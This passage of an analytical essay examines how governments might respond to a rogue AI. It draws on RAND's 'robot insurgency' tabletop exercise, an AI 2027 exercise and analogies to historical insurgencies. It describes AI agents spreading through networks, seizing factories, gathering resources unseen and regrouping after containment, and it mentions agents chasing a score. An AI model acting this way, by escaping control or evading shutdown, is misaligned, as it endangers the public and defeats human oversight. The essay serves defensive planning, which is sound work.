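In 2025 RAND ran a role-playing exercise about a "robot insurgency" four times over two months. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

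Many players said the country's current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because it had already spread so far. In all four runs they wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backups for essential services and a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. In one run they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to organise a response.

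Players spent much of the first turn discussing China. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help in closing off networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible. The governments of Afghanistan and Syria fell to insurgents after losing their backers, and a rogue AI would gain a similar advantage if its strongest potential pursuers were preparing to fight each other.

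Confusion about who is responsible also arises outside exercises. After computer failures disrupted American air travel and a large bank in November 2026, the homeland security secretary repeated an unnamed contact's view that superintelligence could be the cause, according to IBTimes UK. The investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

RAND's exercise shows what the players expected, and only some of them were officials. According to Smith and colleagues' table, current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts at RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Players did not have to prepare, and the researchers had written both turns beforehand, so the AI did not react to anything the players did. The scenario also assumed that the AI had already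 spread around the world and begun seizing factories, so the exercise is not evidence of whether a scattered AI could get that far. It does suggest that the people who would have to respond don't think they have the means, which is worrying in itself.

Another exercise, in Washington, used *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. One player recalled that an AI went rogue so obviously that the players shut down AI systems worldwide and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI was at large, so the players concluded that they had lost.

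That ending was also a judgement, since the players agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and did not play out how. But the exercise raises a problem that the insurgency argument misses. By unplugging everything, the players also switched off the AI systems that might have helped them find the rogue AI, whereas Iraq, Sri Lanka and Colombia wore down their insurgents with armies that grew stronger during the campaign. It is unclear whether defenders should rely on a powerful AI of their own, since it might go rogue as well. Gruetzemacher discusses proposals for AI that would hunt down a rogue system, but warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

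### What defenders can take from it

If scattered forces usually have to gather resources before they can take power, defenders should watch for signs that an AI has begun to do so. These might include unexplained growth in the computing hardware, money, factories or robots it controls, or a government or company starting to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced chips by monitoring shipments and keeping inventories, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists. The same records could help with a rogue AI, but they would be less useful if it were working through the legitimate owner of a data centre, because the chips would still be at their recorded location.

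The shift from hiding to gathering may be the best time to act, but that doesn't justify leaving a scattered AI alone until then, because the shift might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Defenders might also watch the wrong place, as the Afghan government did in 2021 when it sent reinforcements to the south while the Taliban were taking the north. Verma's concern about detection also applies, since a plan that depends on spotting a change of behaviour will fail if nobody can see the behaviour.

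Defenders should also not treat a surviving remnant as harmless. The Islamic State went from perhaps 700 members in hiding to governing Mosul in under three years. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. He warns that lifting the restrictions before removing the AI would recreate the original problem. The AI may be in a better position the second time, since it may have learned from its first attempt. Giap did much better at Dien Bien Phu because he had learned from Na San.

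Restrictions on networks and power hurt ordinary people every day they stay in place, so governments would be under heavy pressure to lift them. Gruetzemacher thinks recovery could begin while a contained remnant still existed, though it would be slower and more painful. He mentions leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, or replacing the affected computers and networks, but doubts anyone would do it short of a near-existential disaster. Governments would more likely decide at some point that the remnant was small enough to live with. Pastrana made a roughly similar decision about FARC's zone when he thought talks were worth the risk, and FARC used the time to train recruits.

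Preparation could make the harm from shutdowns easier to bear. Gruetzemacher would prioritize making food and medicine supplies more resilient and adding spare capacity to power systems, because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. He also thinks that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI that was considering a takeover. That might work on a system that planned carefully and had something to lose, but it would not deter agents like those of July, which were chasing a score and probably never considered what OpenAI would do to them afterwards.
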